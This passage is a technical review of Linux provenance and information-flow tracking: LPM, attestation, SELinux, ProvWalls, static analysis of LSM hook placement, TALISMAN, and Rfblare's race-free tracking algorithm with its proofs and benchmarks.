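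To authenticate the origin of network traffic, LPM replaces Hi-Fi's packet identifiers with digital signatures and drops any incoming packet whose signature fails the check. If an attacker alters a signature, LPM therefore drops the packet instead of accepting it with a false history. But LPM remains compatible with machines that don't run it, so if an attacker removes the signature, the packet may look like ordinary traffic unless the receiver knows which machines should sign.

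Signing cut throughput from 4,490 to 482 megabits per second in a test between two programs on one machine. Signing once every ten packets raised it to about 1,600. Administrators can also return to Hi-Fi's identifiers, which add almost no overhead but are open to attack.

### Measured boot, attestation and SELinux

A complete record is of little use if an attacker can replace the recorder. Bates and colleagues installed LPM on a machine with a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). At startup, each component from the firmware through the boot loader to the kernel measures the next by computing a cryptographic hash of it before running it. The kernel then measures the recorder and other programs in the same way, using Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). The TPM stores a running hash of all these measurements, so software that loads later cannot erase earlier measurements.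 They also used Intel's Trusted Boot, which stops the machine from starting with a modified kernel.

Attestation lets a remote user check the result by comparing measurements signed by the TPM with known good values. If an attacker restarts the machine with an ordinary kernel to avoid being recorded, the machine will fail this check. But the measurements are hashes that only identify the software, so a kernel with a missing hook will pass if its hash is the expected one. Pasquier and colleagues add that attestation assumes nobody has tampered with the hardware, and that the system needs separate protection while it runs.

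SELinux supplies that protection by controlling access according to labels on processes and files, so even a process running as root cannot edit the provenance log without the right label. Bates and colleagues needed a policy module of only 135 lines to protect the recorder and its storage. The policy fixes a weakness they had criticized in Hi-Fi, which left both exposed to root.

An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw could switch off LPM. SELinux makes such an attack harder by limiting what each program can do, but it runs in the same kernel. "Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel" explains that nothing protects LPM from the rest of the kernel, so its conclusion that LPM can be disabled only by restarting the machine with a different kernel is too strong.

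The recorder also needs its own limits, because LPM exempts it from provenance capture. The sample policy that Bates and colleagues published in 2014 marks the recorder as "permissive", a setting under which SELinux logs violations without blocking them. If an administrator left this setting on, SELinux would not stop a hijacked recorder from violating the policy.

### False dependencies in a complete record

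A record that includes every flow can also suggest many that never happened. When mogrify converts a.png and b.png, LPM links each output to both inputs, as Hi-Fi would, so only two of the four dependencies are real. If mogrify read 100 images before writing any of them, there would be 10,000 possible dependencies, of which only 100 would be real.

Bates and colleagues modified ImageMagick, the software that includes mogrify, to report which input produced which output. When a report arrives, LPM's recorder identifies the sending process, looks up that program's hash in IMA's list, and accepts the report only if the hash matches a known good version. It then adds direct edges from a.jpg to a.png and from b.jpg to b.png.

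The check shows that ImageMagick was unmodified when it started. If an attacker takes it over afterwards, it can send false reports, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge. The new edges supplement those from the kernel, and completeness still depends on the kernel's edges. An investigator who follows only the new edges gets a more precise answer but relies on ImageMagick having reported everything.

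False dependencies cause practical problems when software acts on the graph. Bates and colleagues built a file-transfer tool that searches a file's history before sending it and blocks the transfer if the file derives from restricted data. An administrator can allow files derived from either birth dates or social security numbers but block files derived from both. Compressing a file of social security numbers hid them from Spider, a scanner that looks for number patterns, but the provenance graph still linked the compressed file to its source. The slowest search, for an item with 17,696 ancestors, took 21 milliseconds.

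In this tool, a missing edge could let restricted data out, while a false edge would block a harmless file. For example, if a.png were restricted, using only the kernel's edges would also stop b.jpg from leaving.

### Minimal completeness

The volume of data led Bates, Tian and colleagues, in *Taming the Costs of Trustworthy Provenance through Policy Reduction*, to a more limited guarantee. Their module, ProvWalls (2017), records the full history of one chosen application and leaves out events that cannot affect it. Let H(x) be every event in the true history of an item x, and let P(G, x) be the history that a search of graph G returns. They define three levels of completeness:

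| Graph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Complete | P(G, x) = H(x) for every process and object on the system |
| Selectively complete | P(G, x) = H(x) for every item in a chosen set; other histories may have gaps |
| Minimally complete | As for selectively complete, and the graph keeps events from other histories only if the chosen items' histories need them |

It is hard to know in advance which events will matter. A web server may have no connection to a file today and read it tomorrow, when it is too late to record who wrote it. ProvWalls addresses this by using the SELinux policy, which defines the flows that the kernel will permit. It starts with the application, its helper programs and the parts of the operating system they depend on. It then adds everything with permission to write to something already in the set, and repeats this until nothing is left to add. Finally, it adds the data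 files that no program outside the set can write to. The result is the application's trusted computing base, meaning everything that could influence the application. For a web server, this included the FTP server, Firefox and SSH.

Bates and colleagues argue that a backward search from the application then returns the same history as it would in a complete graph. They take that complete graph as given, noting that neither LPM nor Hi-Fi has a formal proof of completeness. The argument also assumes the policy doesn't change. If an administrator later allowed a new program to write to the web server's files, that program's earlier history would be missing.

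The guarantee covers only what flows into the application. If an investigator chose a coding agent as the application, the record could support the claim that nothing from payroll.txt reached the agent, but not that nothing from the agent reached a public folder, because ProvWalls can ignore what other programs do with the agent's output. The definition of minimal completeness also excludes the agent's own write to a file that can never influence the agent. The rule Bates and colleagues published would keep that write, since it records an event if either the process or the object has a label in the set.

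The method also requires the application to have its own SELinux label, as every tested application did. If a coding agent shared a label with the user's other programs, the record would include all of those programs too.

Compared with Provmon, ProvWalls cut storage by 36% for a web server under attack, 54% for an FTP server and 89% for a machine hosting a virtual machine. To get the 89%, Bates and colleagues removed the virtual machine's label from the set by hand. The SELinux policy allowed the virtual machine to influence its host, but they assumed virtualisation would prevent this. If an attacker broke out of the virtual machine, their actions inside it could be missing from the record.

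## Checking the hooks: static analysis of information flows in Linux

Bates and colleagues based LPM's completeness on earlier studies of where the LSM hooks sit in the kernel. That work began at IBM around 2002, when LSM was still a patch that its developers hoped to merge into the main kernel. Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards, in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, counted 216 hooks in Linux 2.4.16. Any function inside the kernel might touch a sensitive object, whereas requests at the system-call boundary all pass through one well-known interface. The researchers thought it impractical to verify the hooks by hand, so they built one set of tools to analyse the source code and another to observe a running kernel.

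### What the 2002 studies checked

Zhang and colleagues analysed the source code with CQUAL, a program that checks extra labels on the types of variables in C. They put the label "unchecked" on each variable that held a controlled object, at the point where the code declared it. In the code that followed a hook on the object, they replaced the variable with a new one labelled "checked". CQUAL then reported where an unchecked object could reach a function that required a checked one.

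CQUAL reported 524 of these type errors in Linux 2.4.9, 431 of them in the networking code. Most were false alarms, many of them from functions that only initialised an object or counted references to it. Zhang and colleagues identified these functions by hand and marked them as safe, which left 126 errors. They showed that one error, the file-descriptor race described earlier, was exploitable, and later kernels included a fix.

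The method could also miss errors. When code assigned an inode from a directory entry to a variable already labelled "checked", CQUAL inferred that the inode had been checked too. Zhang and colleagues knew how to fix this but had not yet done so. They also ignored global variables, which accounted for fewer than 2% of the controlled objects.

For the runtime study, Edwards and colleagues modified Linux 2.4.16 to log hooks and controlled operations as they ran. They assumed that most hooks were already in the right place and looked for inconsistencies, such as an operation that followed a hook only some of the time. For example, the current system call for changing a process's group memberships had a hook, but an older 16-bit version, kept for compatibility, had none. LSM's developers patched every anomaly the study reported except the missing check on reads of memory-mapped files, which they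 accepted.

A runtime log covers only the code that runs, and LMBench, one of the benchmarks in the study, exercises about 20% of the kernel. Edwards and colleagues also logged just one system call in twenty, because the disk could not keep up with more, and they analysed only the file system in detail. Looking for inconsistencies also misses any operation that never has a hook, because the absence is consistent. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledged this and expected that people could catch such cases by reviewing the results.

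Neither study contained a proof, though the term "formally verified" suggests one. Their results improved LSM by leading to five new or revised hooks, and a serious search found no problems with the other hooks. But the search had known gaps, so it could not show that every path had a hook, even in the two kernels the researchers examined.

### Flows that avoid the hooks

The 2002 studies looked for access to kernel objects without authorization. *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux* (Georget, Jaume and colleagues, 2017) addresses a question closer to provenance, whether a system call can move information from one container to another without passing through a hook. A container is anything that stores information, such as a file, a pipe, a message queue or a process's memory.

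Three information-flow trackers built on LSM, Laminar, KBlare and Weir, motivated the static analysis. They attach labels to containers and propagate those labels when data moves. If a flow bypasses the hooks, the destination doesn't get the right label. In a provenance system, the same missed flow would leave an edge out of the graph.

Georget and colleagues represented each system call as a graph whose nodes are instructions and whose edges lead to the instructions that could come next. A path from the start of the call to its return is one way the call might run. The code has many jumps, mostly for handling errors, and one of them might skip the hook and still reach the operation.

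They define two sets of paths:

- **P** contains the paths that produce a flow without meeting a hook.
- **I** contains the paths that the analysis shows to be impossible, meaning that no real execution can follow them.

Complete mediation holds when P ⊆ I, so that every path in P is also in I.

The second set is necessary because a graph contains paths that the program can never take. Suppose a system call runs its hook only if the requested length is above zero, and later copies data only if the length is above zero. The graph includes a path that skips the hook and then copies the data, so this path belongs to P. The program could follow it only if the length were zero at the first test and above zero at the second. If nothing changes the length between the tests, the path also belongs to I, and the missing hook does no harm.

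### Showing that a path is impossible

Georget and colleagues wrote their analysis as a plugin for GCC, the compiler that turns the kernel's C code into machine code. The plugin examines the code after GCC has optimised it, in a simplified internal form called GIMPLE, so it works on something close to what the processor will run. Where a hook or a flow is inside another function, GCC copies that function's body into the graph so that the plugin can analyse it.

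The plugin traces each path backwards from the instructions that the researchers have marked as producing flows. It discards any path on which it meets a hook, and adds to P any path that reaches the start of the system call without one. It then follows each path in P forwards and collects the constraints that each step places on the program's variables. The Yices solver checks whether any values could satisfy all the constraints.

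*Suivi de flux d'information correct sous Linux* (Georget, Jaume and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of a path that stores the address of y in x, writes 3 to the location x points to, and then takes a branch that requires y to be less than 2.

| Step | Constraints so far | Can they all hold? |
|---|---|---|
| x = &y | x is the address of y | Yes |
| *x = 3 | x is the address of y; y = 3 | Yes |
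| Branch requiring y < 2 | x is the address of y; y = 3; y < 2 | No |

The path is impossible, so it belongs to I. If the code called another function just before the branch, the plugin would discard the constraint y = 3, because it assumes that a function call may alter any variable whose address the program has taken. The remaining constraints could all hold, so the plugin would treat the path as possible.

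A single loop gives a graph infinitely many paths, so the plugin treats paths as equivalent if they differ only in how many times they repeat the loop, and it examines only the one without repetitions. This alone could make it rule out paths that are possible. In an example from Georget and colleagues, a counter starts at 0 and goes up by one on each iteration, and the code after the loop tests whether the counter is above 10. On the path without repetitions, the counter is still 0, so the test looks impossible to pass, although enough iterations would make it possible. The plugin therefore discards its constraints on every variable that the loop changes.

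Discarding constraints can make an impossible path look possible, but not the reverse. (One sentence in the French paper states this the wrong way round, although the sentence before it is correct.) If the plugin finds every path in P impossible, the result is reliable as long as the researchers marked the right instructions. If it reports a possible path, someone still has to check whether the path is real.

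### Results by family of system call

Georget and colleagues applied the analysis to Linux 4.3. Of the 38 system calls in their results, 31 passed.

| Family | Passed | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files | All 10, including read, write and sendfile | None |
| Moving data through pipes | None of 3 | splice: no hook when data moves from pipe to pipe; tee: no hook; vmsplice: one possible path |
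| Sending and receiving on sockets | 6 of 8 | sendmmsg and recvmmsg, which handle several messages at once: one possible path each |
| Creating processes and running programs | All 5 | None |
| Message queues | 2 of 4, the System V calls | mq_timedsend and mq_timedreceive, the POSIX calls: no hook |
| Memory | All 8, including mmap, shmat and ptrace | None |

The passes rest on different kinds of evidence. For creating processes and for ordinary sends and receives, P was empty, so the result did not depend on the solver. For reading and writing files, P contained paths, but the solver ruled them all out. For ptrace and two calls that copy data between processes' memory, some paths without a hook remained possible, and these three passes depend on Georget and colleagues' judgement that the paths did not produce "an actual flow".

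The single possible path in each of vmsplice, sendmmsg and recvmmsg could be a false alarm, but the problems in tee and the two POSIX message-queue calls are almost certainly real, because those calls contain no hook at all.

The POSIX result affects LPM because LPM's claim covers message queues and relies on LSM's hooks. Linux has two kinds of message queue, and the send and receive calls for the POSIX kind had no LSM hook. If the script in the earlier example used such a queue to send the text of notes.txt to the helper, a monitor relying on the hooks could not record the message. A monitor that recorded both processes opening the queue could still assume that information might have passed between them, as Hi-Fi does for mapped files.

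Georget and colleagues concluded that LSM is still suitable for tracking information flows, because the problematic executions are a small fraction of the total and developers can add the missing hooks. That is reasonable advice for someone building a tracker, but it is less reassuring to an investigator who wants to claim that a flow never happened. A program's author controls which system calls it makes, and one uncovered call is enough to break a path in the graph. A monitor on an unmodified Linux 4.3 kernel could not support such a claim about flows between processes unless other evidence ruled out the uncovered calls.

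### What a passing system call can still miss

The plugin could find the hooks automatically, but finding the instructions that produce flows was harder. Georget and colleagues used several heuristics, looking for places where the code takes locks, finishes its checks, calls hardware-specific functions or calls a function through a pointer. They then marked the relevant function calls in the source. If they overlooked a flow, no path through it would enter P, and the system call could pass with that flow unexamined.

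Even deciding where a flow occurs can be difficult. For a program writing to a file, Georget and colleagues ask whether the flow happens when the kernel copies the data into its cache, when it updates the file's size, or when it writes the data to disk.

Georget and colleagues also assumed that every flow needs at least one system call, and they analysed each call separately. This works for reading a file, because the kernel copies the data during the call. With mapped files and shared memory, however, data can move after the call has returned, so mmap's passing result covers only the setup of the mapping. The analysis also couldn't show what happens when two system calls overlap. They listed both problems as ongoing work, and their tracker, Rfblare, handles them with a different method.

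Another limit of the 2017 property is that it requires a hook on the path but does not require the hook to receive the same object that the later code uses. A flow with the same fault as the 2002 file-descriptor race would therefore satisfy the property. CQUAL found that race because it tracked whether the variable in use was the one that had passed the check. A complete argument would need both kinds of analysis on the same version of the kernel.

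### How the guarantee ages

The kernel version matters because, as Jaeger and colleagues warned in 2002, an ordinary change to Linux could let a program reach an operation without the hook that used to guard it. They wanted kernel developers to repeat the analysis as a regression test, comparing each result with the previous one so that only new errors would need attention. The static part would add about ten minutes to a kernel build.

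Much of the comparison could run automatically, but someone would also need to review the researchers' judgements. A function on Zhang and colleagues' "safe" list might later start doing something that needs a hook. The set of instructions that Georget and colleagues marked could also become incomplete, because the plugin will ignore any new way of copying data until somebody marks it.

Adding the missing hooks also takes continuing work. Georget and colleagues proposed changes to LSM, and the developers of CamFlow (2018), a later provenance monitor, turned them into a kernel patch. They released versions for Linux 4.14.10 in January 2018 and 5.15.4 in November 2021. CamFlow's developers (2021) wrote that the later version implements the suggested changes "(and more)".

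Because CamFlow runs on a patched kernel, a completeness claim for it may not hold for a monitor on an unpatched kernel, even if both use LSM. The 2017 results from Georget and colleagues are for Linux 4.3. Adding their hooks to 5.15.4 closes the gaps they found, but it doesn't show whether the versions in between introduced others.

It is unclear how many of the seven problems remain in the mainline kernels of 2025 and 2026. CamFlow's developers were still releasing a separate patch in late 2021, which suggests that mainline Linux had not adopted all the changes by then. The current documentation for Wright and colleagues' framework describes security fields for System V message queues and shared memory. Security modules can store data in these fields, but their presence doesn't show that every path calls a hook.

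The Linux kernel's *Linux Security Module Subsystem* page still describes LSM as an access control framework, so a hook that only a provenance monitor needs may be hard to justify to the maintainers. Someone would have to inspect the current code or repeat the analysis to find out which gaps remain. Georget and colleagues wrote their plugin for GCC 4.8, so repeating the analysis would probably mean adapting the plugin to a newer compiler first.

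Until someone does this, an investigator should treat the kernel version and its patches as part of the evidence, because knowing that the monitor uses LSM is not enough to establish which flows it could have observed.

### TALISMAN and the code behind the hooks

A correctly placed hook only gives a security module the chance to act, and the module's own code may still contain errors. *TALISMAN* (Capobianco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem. It noted that researchers had developed many ways to find missing checks but none to find flaws that let a program tamper with the monitor's decisions, and that nobody had examined the requirement to verify the monitor's correctness.

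TALISMAN, a static analysis tool, traces where a module gets the subject, object and operation that it checks against its policy. It reports cases where data from an untrusted program could corrupt these values.

A strict version of this test would report too many violations, because the checks the module performs depend on the program's request. Deleting a file, for example, needs different checks from reading one. Capobianco and colleagues therefore allowed a request to determine the sequence of checks. This removed about 60% of the violations of this kind for SELinux, and about 90% for two other access control modules, AppArmor and Tomoyo.

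TALISMAN analysed 145 hook functions across the three modules, with 351 arguments to authorization checks. It verified 80% of the arguments, including some that used untrusted data in an expected way. The other 20% were not necessarily flaws but needed manual review.

One real problem was that AppArmor and Tomoyo, which identify files by pathname, don't always interpret a name as the file system does. Some Linux directories ignore case, so a request for "FOO" may open a file called "foo". AppArmor would look up its rules for "FOO" and could allow access that its rules for "foo" forbid. A maintainer of the kernel's file-system layer confirmed the problem, and Capobianco and colleagues were exploring patches when they published.

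They did not apply TALISMAN to a provenance monitor, but one can make similar mistakes. If it recorded the pathname from the request, its log could name "FOO" when the kernel had opened "foo", and a search for the history of "foo" would miss the access. Hi-Fi avoids this error by identifying files by inode number.

A module can also return before it has checked or recorded anything. In SELinux, one function approves access without consulting the policy if the kernel has marked an inode as private. A provenance module with a similar exception would not record the access, even though the kernel had called its hook. The 2017 analysis would not detect the omission, because it does not examine the module code that the hook calls.

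## Rfblare: a proved method for concurrent flows and shared memory

Georget and colleagues tested whether Linux 4.3 has a hook on every path. This property ensures that a monitor runs at some point during each flow, but the monitor can't determine when the data moved. The hook runs first, and the kernel copies the data later in the same system call. The process may sleep in between while other processes run, so a monitor can record two flows in the opposite order from the one in which their data moved.

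In *Suivi de flux d'information correct sous Linux*, Georget and colleagues therefore call the hook a necessary condition for correct tracking and look for a sufficient one. They developed Rfblare, a race-free version of KBlare, which was one of the three trackers that had led them to study the hooks. They proved its algorithm correct with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### How text gets ahead of its label

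Georget and colleagues devised an attack that uses five containers. A sender process reads a source file and writes the text to a pipe. A receiver process reads the pipe and writes to a destination file. The receiver starts first, so its read call passes the hook, finds the pipe empty and waits.

In KBlare, Laminar and Weir, a container's label is a set of tags that name the possible sources of its contents. When a hook runs for a flow from a to b, the tracker adds a's tags to b's label. The table traces the source file's text and its tag.

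| Step | Event | Text reaches | Tag reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hook runs for pipe → receiver | – | – |
| 2 | The hook runs for source → sender | – | sender |
| 3 | The kernel copies source → sender | sender | – |
| 4 | The sender's read call ends | – | – |
| 5 | The hook runs for sender → pipe | – | pipe |
| 6 | The kernel copies sender → pipe | pipe | – |
| 7 | The kernel copies pipe → receiver | receiver | – |
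| 8 | The receiver's read call ends | – | – |
| 9 | The sender's write call ends | – | – |
| 10 | The hook runs for receiver → destination | – | – |
| 11 | The kernel copies receiver → destination | destination | – |
| 12 | The receiver's write call ends | – | – |

The tracker copies the pipe's tags to the receiver at step 1, before the pipe has the source's tag. The text reaches the receiver at step 7, when no hook runs, so the destination file ends up with the source's text but not its tag. Each container in this chain passes information to every later one, which makes ten pairs. The tracker records six and misses the four from the source or the sender to the receiver or the destination.

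A provenance graph that takes its times from the hooks fails in the same way. All four edges are in the record, but the edge from the pipe to the receiver has time 1 and the edge from the sender to the pipe has time 5. A backward search from the destination file reaches the pipe and then rejects the sender's write because it appears to come after the receiver's read. The search can therefore miss an indirect flow even when the record contains every direct one. An investigator could ignore the times, but the search would then also include everything written to the pipe after the read.

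The attack works reliably on KBlare and doesn't need two processors, because the receiver gives up the processor while it waits. An ordinary file would work instead of the pipe, but the timing would be harder to arrange. For Weir, which runs on Android, Georget and colleagues wrote two small apps, one with a send button and one with a receive button. When the user pressed "send" first, Weir's log showed the tag reaching the receiving app. When the user pressed "receive" first, the same text appeared on the screen, but the tag stopped at the pipe.

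Laminar resists the attack because it runs each read or write call entirely inside a critical section, so conflicting calls cannot overlap. However, a read from a slow network file system might then hold up every other read and write. Programs that wait on an empty pipe would also get stuck, since the writer could never start. Laminar avoids this by requiring that reads from a pipe never wait, but KBlare and Weir cannot require this because they have to run existing programs unchanged.

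Moving the hooks closer to the copying would help, and Hi-Fi's designers had done something similar for network messages. Georget and colleagues left the existing hooks in place because other security modules might depend on their positions.

This race concerns the order of flows, which LSM does not control. *UNICORN* (2020), which describes an intrusion detector based on provenance graphs, states that LSM eliminates race conditions by placing its checks inside the kernel. That is broadly right for races in which a thread rewrites an argument, such as a file name, after a recorder has read it.

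*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to capture events with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel. It recommends attaching these programs to the LSM hooks, partly because the hooks resist rewritten arguments and partly because one attachment per operation is enough to show whether the kernel's security modules allowed it. But a recorder with only that attachment can record when a flow may begin, not when it ends, so it cannot determine which flows overlapped.

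### Flows that open and close

Georget and colleagues' solution is to treat a flow as something that lasts for a period of time. They count a process's memory as a container, but not the process itself, because Linux lets two processes share all their memory. A flow from container a to container b has three kinds of event:

- **Enable:** from this point on, the kernel may copy data from a to b.
- **Execute:** some of a's contents move to b. This can happen once, many times or never.
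- **Disable:** no more data can move as part of this flow.

The tracker observes the enable and disable events but never the execute events, so it can determine only that a flow executes after its enable event and before its disable event. Many histories can therefore fit the same observations, and a tracker that must not miss anything has to allow for all of them.

The algorithm does this with three sets, which it updates after each observed event n:

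- **Enabled(n)** contains the pair (a, b) if a flow from a to b is currently open, meaning that the tracker has observed its enable event but not its disable event.
- **Enabled\*(n)** is the reflexive transitive closure of Enabled(n). It pairs every container with itself, and if it contains (a, b) and (b, c), it also contains (a, c). It therefore covers every chain of open flows.
- **Flows(n)** contains every pair (a, b) for which information from a may have reached b so far.

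The algorithm computes Flows step by step:

Flows(1) = Enabled\*(1)

Flows(n) = Flows(n − 1) ⊙ Enabled\*(n)

The operator ⊙ joins two sets of flows end to end, so (a, c) is in R ⊙ S if (a, b) is in R and (b, c) is in S for some b. The algorithm puts past flows first, so information that has already reached b can move on through any flow that is open now. But if the flow from B to C closed before the flow from A to B opened, A's information could not have reached C by that route, and the algorithm leaves out (A, C).

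The next table applies the algorithm to the attack, using the same step numbers and leaving out the pairs that join a container to itself.

| Step | Observed event | Open flows afterwards | New pairs in Flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enable pipe → receiver | pipe → receiver | pipe → receiver |
| 2 | Enable source → sender | pipe → receiver; source → sender | source → sender |
| 4 | Disable source → sender | pipe → receiver | None |
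| 5 | Enable sender → pipe | pipe → receiver; sender → pipe | sender → pipe; sender → receiver; source → pipe; source → receiver |
| 8 | Disable pipe → receiver | sender → pipe | None |
| 9 | Disable sender → pipe | None | None |
| 10 | Enable receiver → destination | receiver → destination | source, sender, pipe and receiver → destination |
| 12 | Disable receiver → destination | None | None |

At step 5, the receiver's read is still open, so the source's tag passes through the pipe to the receiver immediately, two steps before the text arrives. At step 10, the tag goes on to the destination file. The algorithm finds all ten pairs and, in this case, adds no false ones.

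Rfblare stores only labels, so it can show that the source may have contributed to the destination file but not by which route. A provenance monitor could apply the same idea to a graph by storing an opening and a closing time for every edge. A backward search would keep a deadline, follow only edges that opened before it, and after each edge move the deadline to that edge's closing time if that was earlier. In the attack, the search would follow the edge from the pipe to the receiver, which closed at step 8, and then accept the sender's write because it opened at step 5.

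### Why no flow is missing and no smaller set is safe

Georget and colleagues proved two propositions about Flows. One is that no flow is missing. They call this "soundness", although provenance researchers usually call it completeness. If information from a reaches b in any history that fits the observed events, then (a, b) is in Flows.

The proof is by induction on the number of events. The set of open flows doesn't change between one observed event and the next. Anything that moves during that interval has to move along open flows, so even a long series of copies in an unknown order can only produce pairs that are already in Enabled\*. If Flows was correct up to the start of the interval, joining it to Enabled\* makes it correct up to the next event.

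The other proposition, called "completeness" in the paper, is that every pair in Flows occurs in at least one history that fits the observed events. Suppose (a, c) is in Flows after event n. By the definition of ⊙, information from a may have reached some container b earlier, and a chain of currently open flows leads from b to c. By induction, some possible history brings the information from a to b. That history can continue with the flows in the chain executing one after another. The tracker cannot rule out this continuation because it never observes execute events.

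A tracker with the same observations therefore cannot safely leave out any pair. If it dropped (a, c), it would miss a real flow in some possible history. This is why Georget and colleagues describe Flows as the smallest correct over-approximation in their model.

A tracker with more information could safely record less. Suppose the sender and receiver use an ordinary file, their calls overlap, and the receiver gets the file's old contents. The tracker observes the same events as it would if the receiver had got the new text, so it has to record the flow. A monitor that could observe the copying could safely leave the flow out. The model also leaves out some facts about Linux. For example, reading an empty pipe has to wait for a writer, so only one order of copying was possible in the attack, but the algorithm doesn't use this.

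The model also never removes a tag, so if the script completely overwrites report.txt, the label still includes the sources of the old text. Even the ideal tracker that Georget and colleagues use for comparison, which can observe every copy, keeps these old tags. The second proposition therefore doesn't show that every tag on a file describes something in its current contents.

### Mapped files and shared memory

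Georget and colleagues use the term "continuous flow" for a flow that needs no further system calls once it is open, as with mapped files and shared memory. In his thesis, *Suivi de flux d'information correct pour les systèmes d'exploitation Linux* (2017), Georget describes these flows as overt channels that existing trackers could not cover. Weir doesn't handle mappings, and Laminar's source code contains a comment that something should be done about them.

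Rfblare needs no separate rule for continuous flows. A mapping opens a flow that stays open until the process removes the mapping, and the tracker computes Flows as before. Hi-Fi's designers had left this step to whoever analysed the log. In the earlier example with shared.dat, Rfblare's rules would move payroll.txt's tag as follows:

| Time | Event | payroll.txt's tag reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The helper maps shared.dat, opening shared.dat → helper | – |
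| 2 | The script maps shared.dat, opening script ↔ shared.dat | – |
| 3 | The script reads payroll.txt | script, shared.dat, helper |
| 4 | The helper writes report.txt | report.txt |

The tag passes through the shared file at time 3, although both mappings were created before the read. If the script had removed its mapping before time 3, the tag would have stayed with the script. An analyst who assumed that both mappings lasted until the processes exited could not have told these two cases apart.

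Sharing can also be indirect. If process A shares memory with B, and B shares different memory with C, then B can copy A's data into the memory it shares with C. None of this requires a system call, so a tracker has to treat A and C as connected. KBlare's design keeps a list of shared memory segments for each process but doesn't follow such chains. KBlare's implementation was incomplete, so Georget and colleagues tested a toy version of the design. Depending on the order in which the processes set up their mappings, the toy version sometimes failed to carry the source file's tag to the destination file, even though the text had arrived. In Rfblare, Enabled contains A ↔ B and B ↔ C, and the closure adds A ↔ C.

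They also tried the attack on Rfblare itself. The sender mapped the source file as read-only, the receiver mapped the destination file for reading and writing, and a shared memory segment replaced the pipe. The source's tag reached every container it could have reached, regardless of which connection the processes made last.

### What completeness costs in precision

The closure makes labels less precise as more processes share memory. Suppose five processes form a chain in which each shares memory with the next. Each of the four shared segments allows one direct flow in each direction, for a total of eight. The closure connects every process to the other four, giving 5 × 4 = 20 directed flows. If one process sent a single message to its neighbor and nothing else happened, 19 of those 20 flows never took place. The number of flows grows roughly with the square of the group's size, so ten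 connected processes have 90 possible flows.

Files make this worse, because if each of the five processes reads one private file and then writes one output, all five outputs get the tags of all five inputs. Perhaps five of the resulting 25 links are real. An investigator who finds payroll.txt's tag on an output learns only that a process in the group read the file while the group was connected.

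Because the tracker over-approximates, a missing tag still rules out a flow by any route the tracker covers, so an investigator who mainly needs to show that a flow never happened might accept the extra tags. The tags would be little help to someone trying to find out which of five helper processes leaked a file.

Viet Triem Tong's 2018 talk about the project, *Information flow monitoring at the Operating System level*, listed "taint explosion", the spread of tags to more and more containers, as an open question. The second proposition suggests why it is hard to solve. A better algorithm can't safely remove the extra tags without more information, such as when processes actually used the shared memory. Other designers have accepted the same trade-off. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes CamFlow as making a similar conservative assumption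 about shared state, and *Agent-Warden* over-approximates some causal links on purpose.

Disable events limit false pairs, because a process that leaves the group stops receiving the others' tags. A tracker that misses a disable event keeps a flow open too long and adds false pairs, but it loses no real flows, as it might if it missed an enable event. Houssel and colleagues list memory unmapping and shared-memory detachment among the operations that lacked hooks in Linux 4.3. Those two gaps alone would make a record less precise but not incomplete, unlike the missing hooks for pipes.

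### From the Coq model to a Linux kernel

The Coq proofs cover the model's containers, events and rule for computing Flows. They don't show that Rfblare's code, in a modified Linux 4.7 kernel, follows the model. Someone still has to check that every real flow has an enable event and that the data stops moving by the disable event. The model also puts all events in one sequence, but hooks on different processors can run at the same time, so the code has to put their events in a consistent order.

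The evidence that every flow has an enable event comes from the earlier static analysis, which covered Linux 4.3, not 4.7. If the researchers overlooked a flow, the tracker would not detect that it had opened, and the proof that no flow is missing would not apply to it.

Rfblare uses existing LSM hooks for most enable events. For most disable events, Georget and colleagues added a hook just before a system call returns. They added another for when a debugger detaches from the process it was controlling. They treat debugging as a continuous flow because it gives the two processes many ways to exchange data.

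Some flows need no disable event because the kernel already prevents the race:

- **Running a program:** Linux doesn't let a process write to a program file while another process is executing it, or execute a file while another process is writing to it.
- **Starting a process:** the new process hasn't begun to run, and a hook that Georget and colleagues added runs only after the kernel has copied the parent's memory.
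- **Sending to a message queue:** the kernel copies the message into its own buffer before the security module checks it, so the sender can't change it afterwards.

Mapped files also need no disable hook, because the kernel keeps a list of the processes that have mapped each file and Rfblare checks this list whenever it spreads tags. It treats a read-only mapping as a flow from the file to the process and any other mapping as a flow in both directions. It also monitors permission changes made through mprotect, which Hi-Fi did not record.

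The published list of monitored flows raises some doubts about coverage. It doesn't name splice, tee or vmsplice, the three pipe calls that had failed the static analysis. It includes the POSIX message queues and lists their hooks as already part of LSM, but the static analysis had found no hook in the message queue calls. Georget and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Rfblare is also harder to adopt because it needs a modified kernel. Viet Triem Tong named changes to the core of the system as a disadvantage of information-flow monitoring in general. Nine years after Rfblare, Houssel and colleagues reported that Linux had adopted only some of the missing hooks, and they called the completeness of the LSM interfaces "an open question". They also found that none of the recorders they surveyed checked whether the events it captured were enough for a complete graph.

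### The kernel-compilation test

To measure the performance overhead, Georget and colleagues compiled Linux 4.7 on a virtual machine with eight processors. They gave a unique tag to each of up to 2,000 source files and ran each configuration thirty times. System time is the total time that all processors spent in the kernel, and elapsed time is how long the user waited.

| Configuration | System time (seconds) | Change | Elapsed time (seconds) |
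|---|---|---|---|
| Without Rfblare | 82.95 | – | 170.8 |
| Rfblare, no tags | 84.56 | +1.9% | 170.1 |
| Rfblare, 800 tags | 84.82 | +2.2% | 170.1 |
| Rfblare, 1,600 tags | 86.43 | +4.2% | 171.3 |
| Rfblare, 2,000 tags | 86.92 | +4.8% | 170.6 |

System time rose by about 2 to 5%, while elapsed time showed no significant change. A significant change in elapsed time was unlikely because compiling takes about 1,180 seconds of processor time outside the kernel and only about 83 inside it. With 2,000 tags, Rfblare added roughly four seconds of system time, or about half a second per processor if they share the work evenly. That is less than the margin of error for elapsed time, which is 1.3 to 1.8 seconds.

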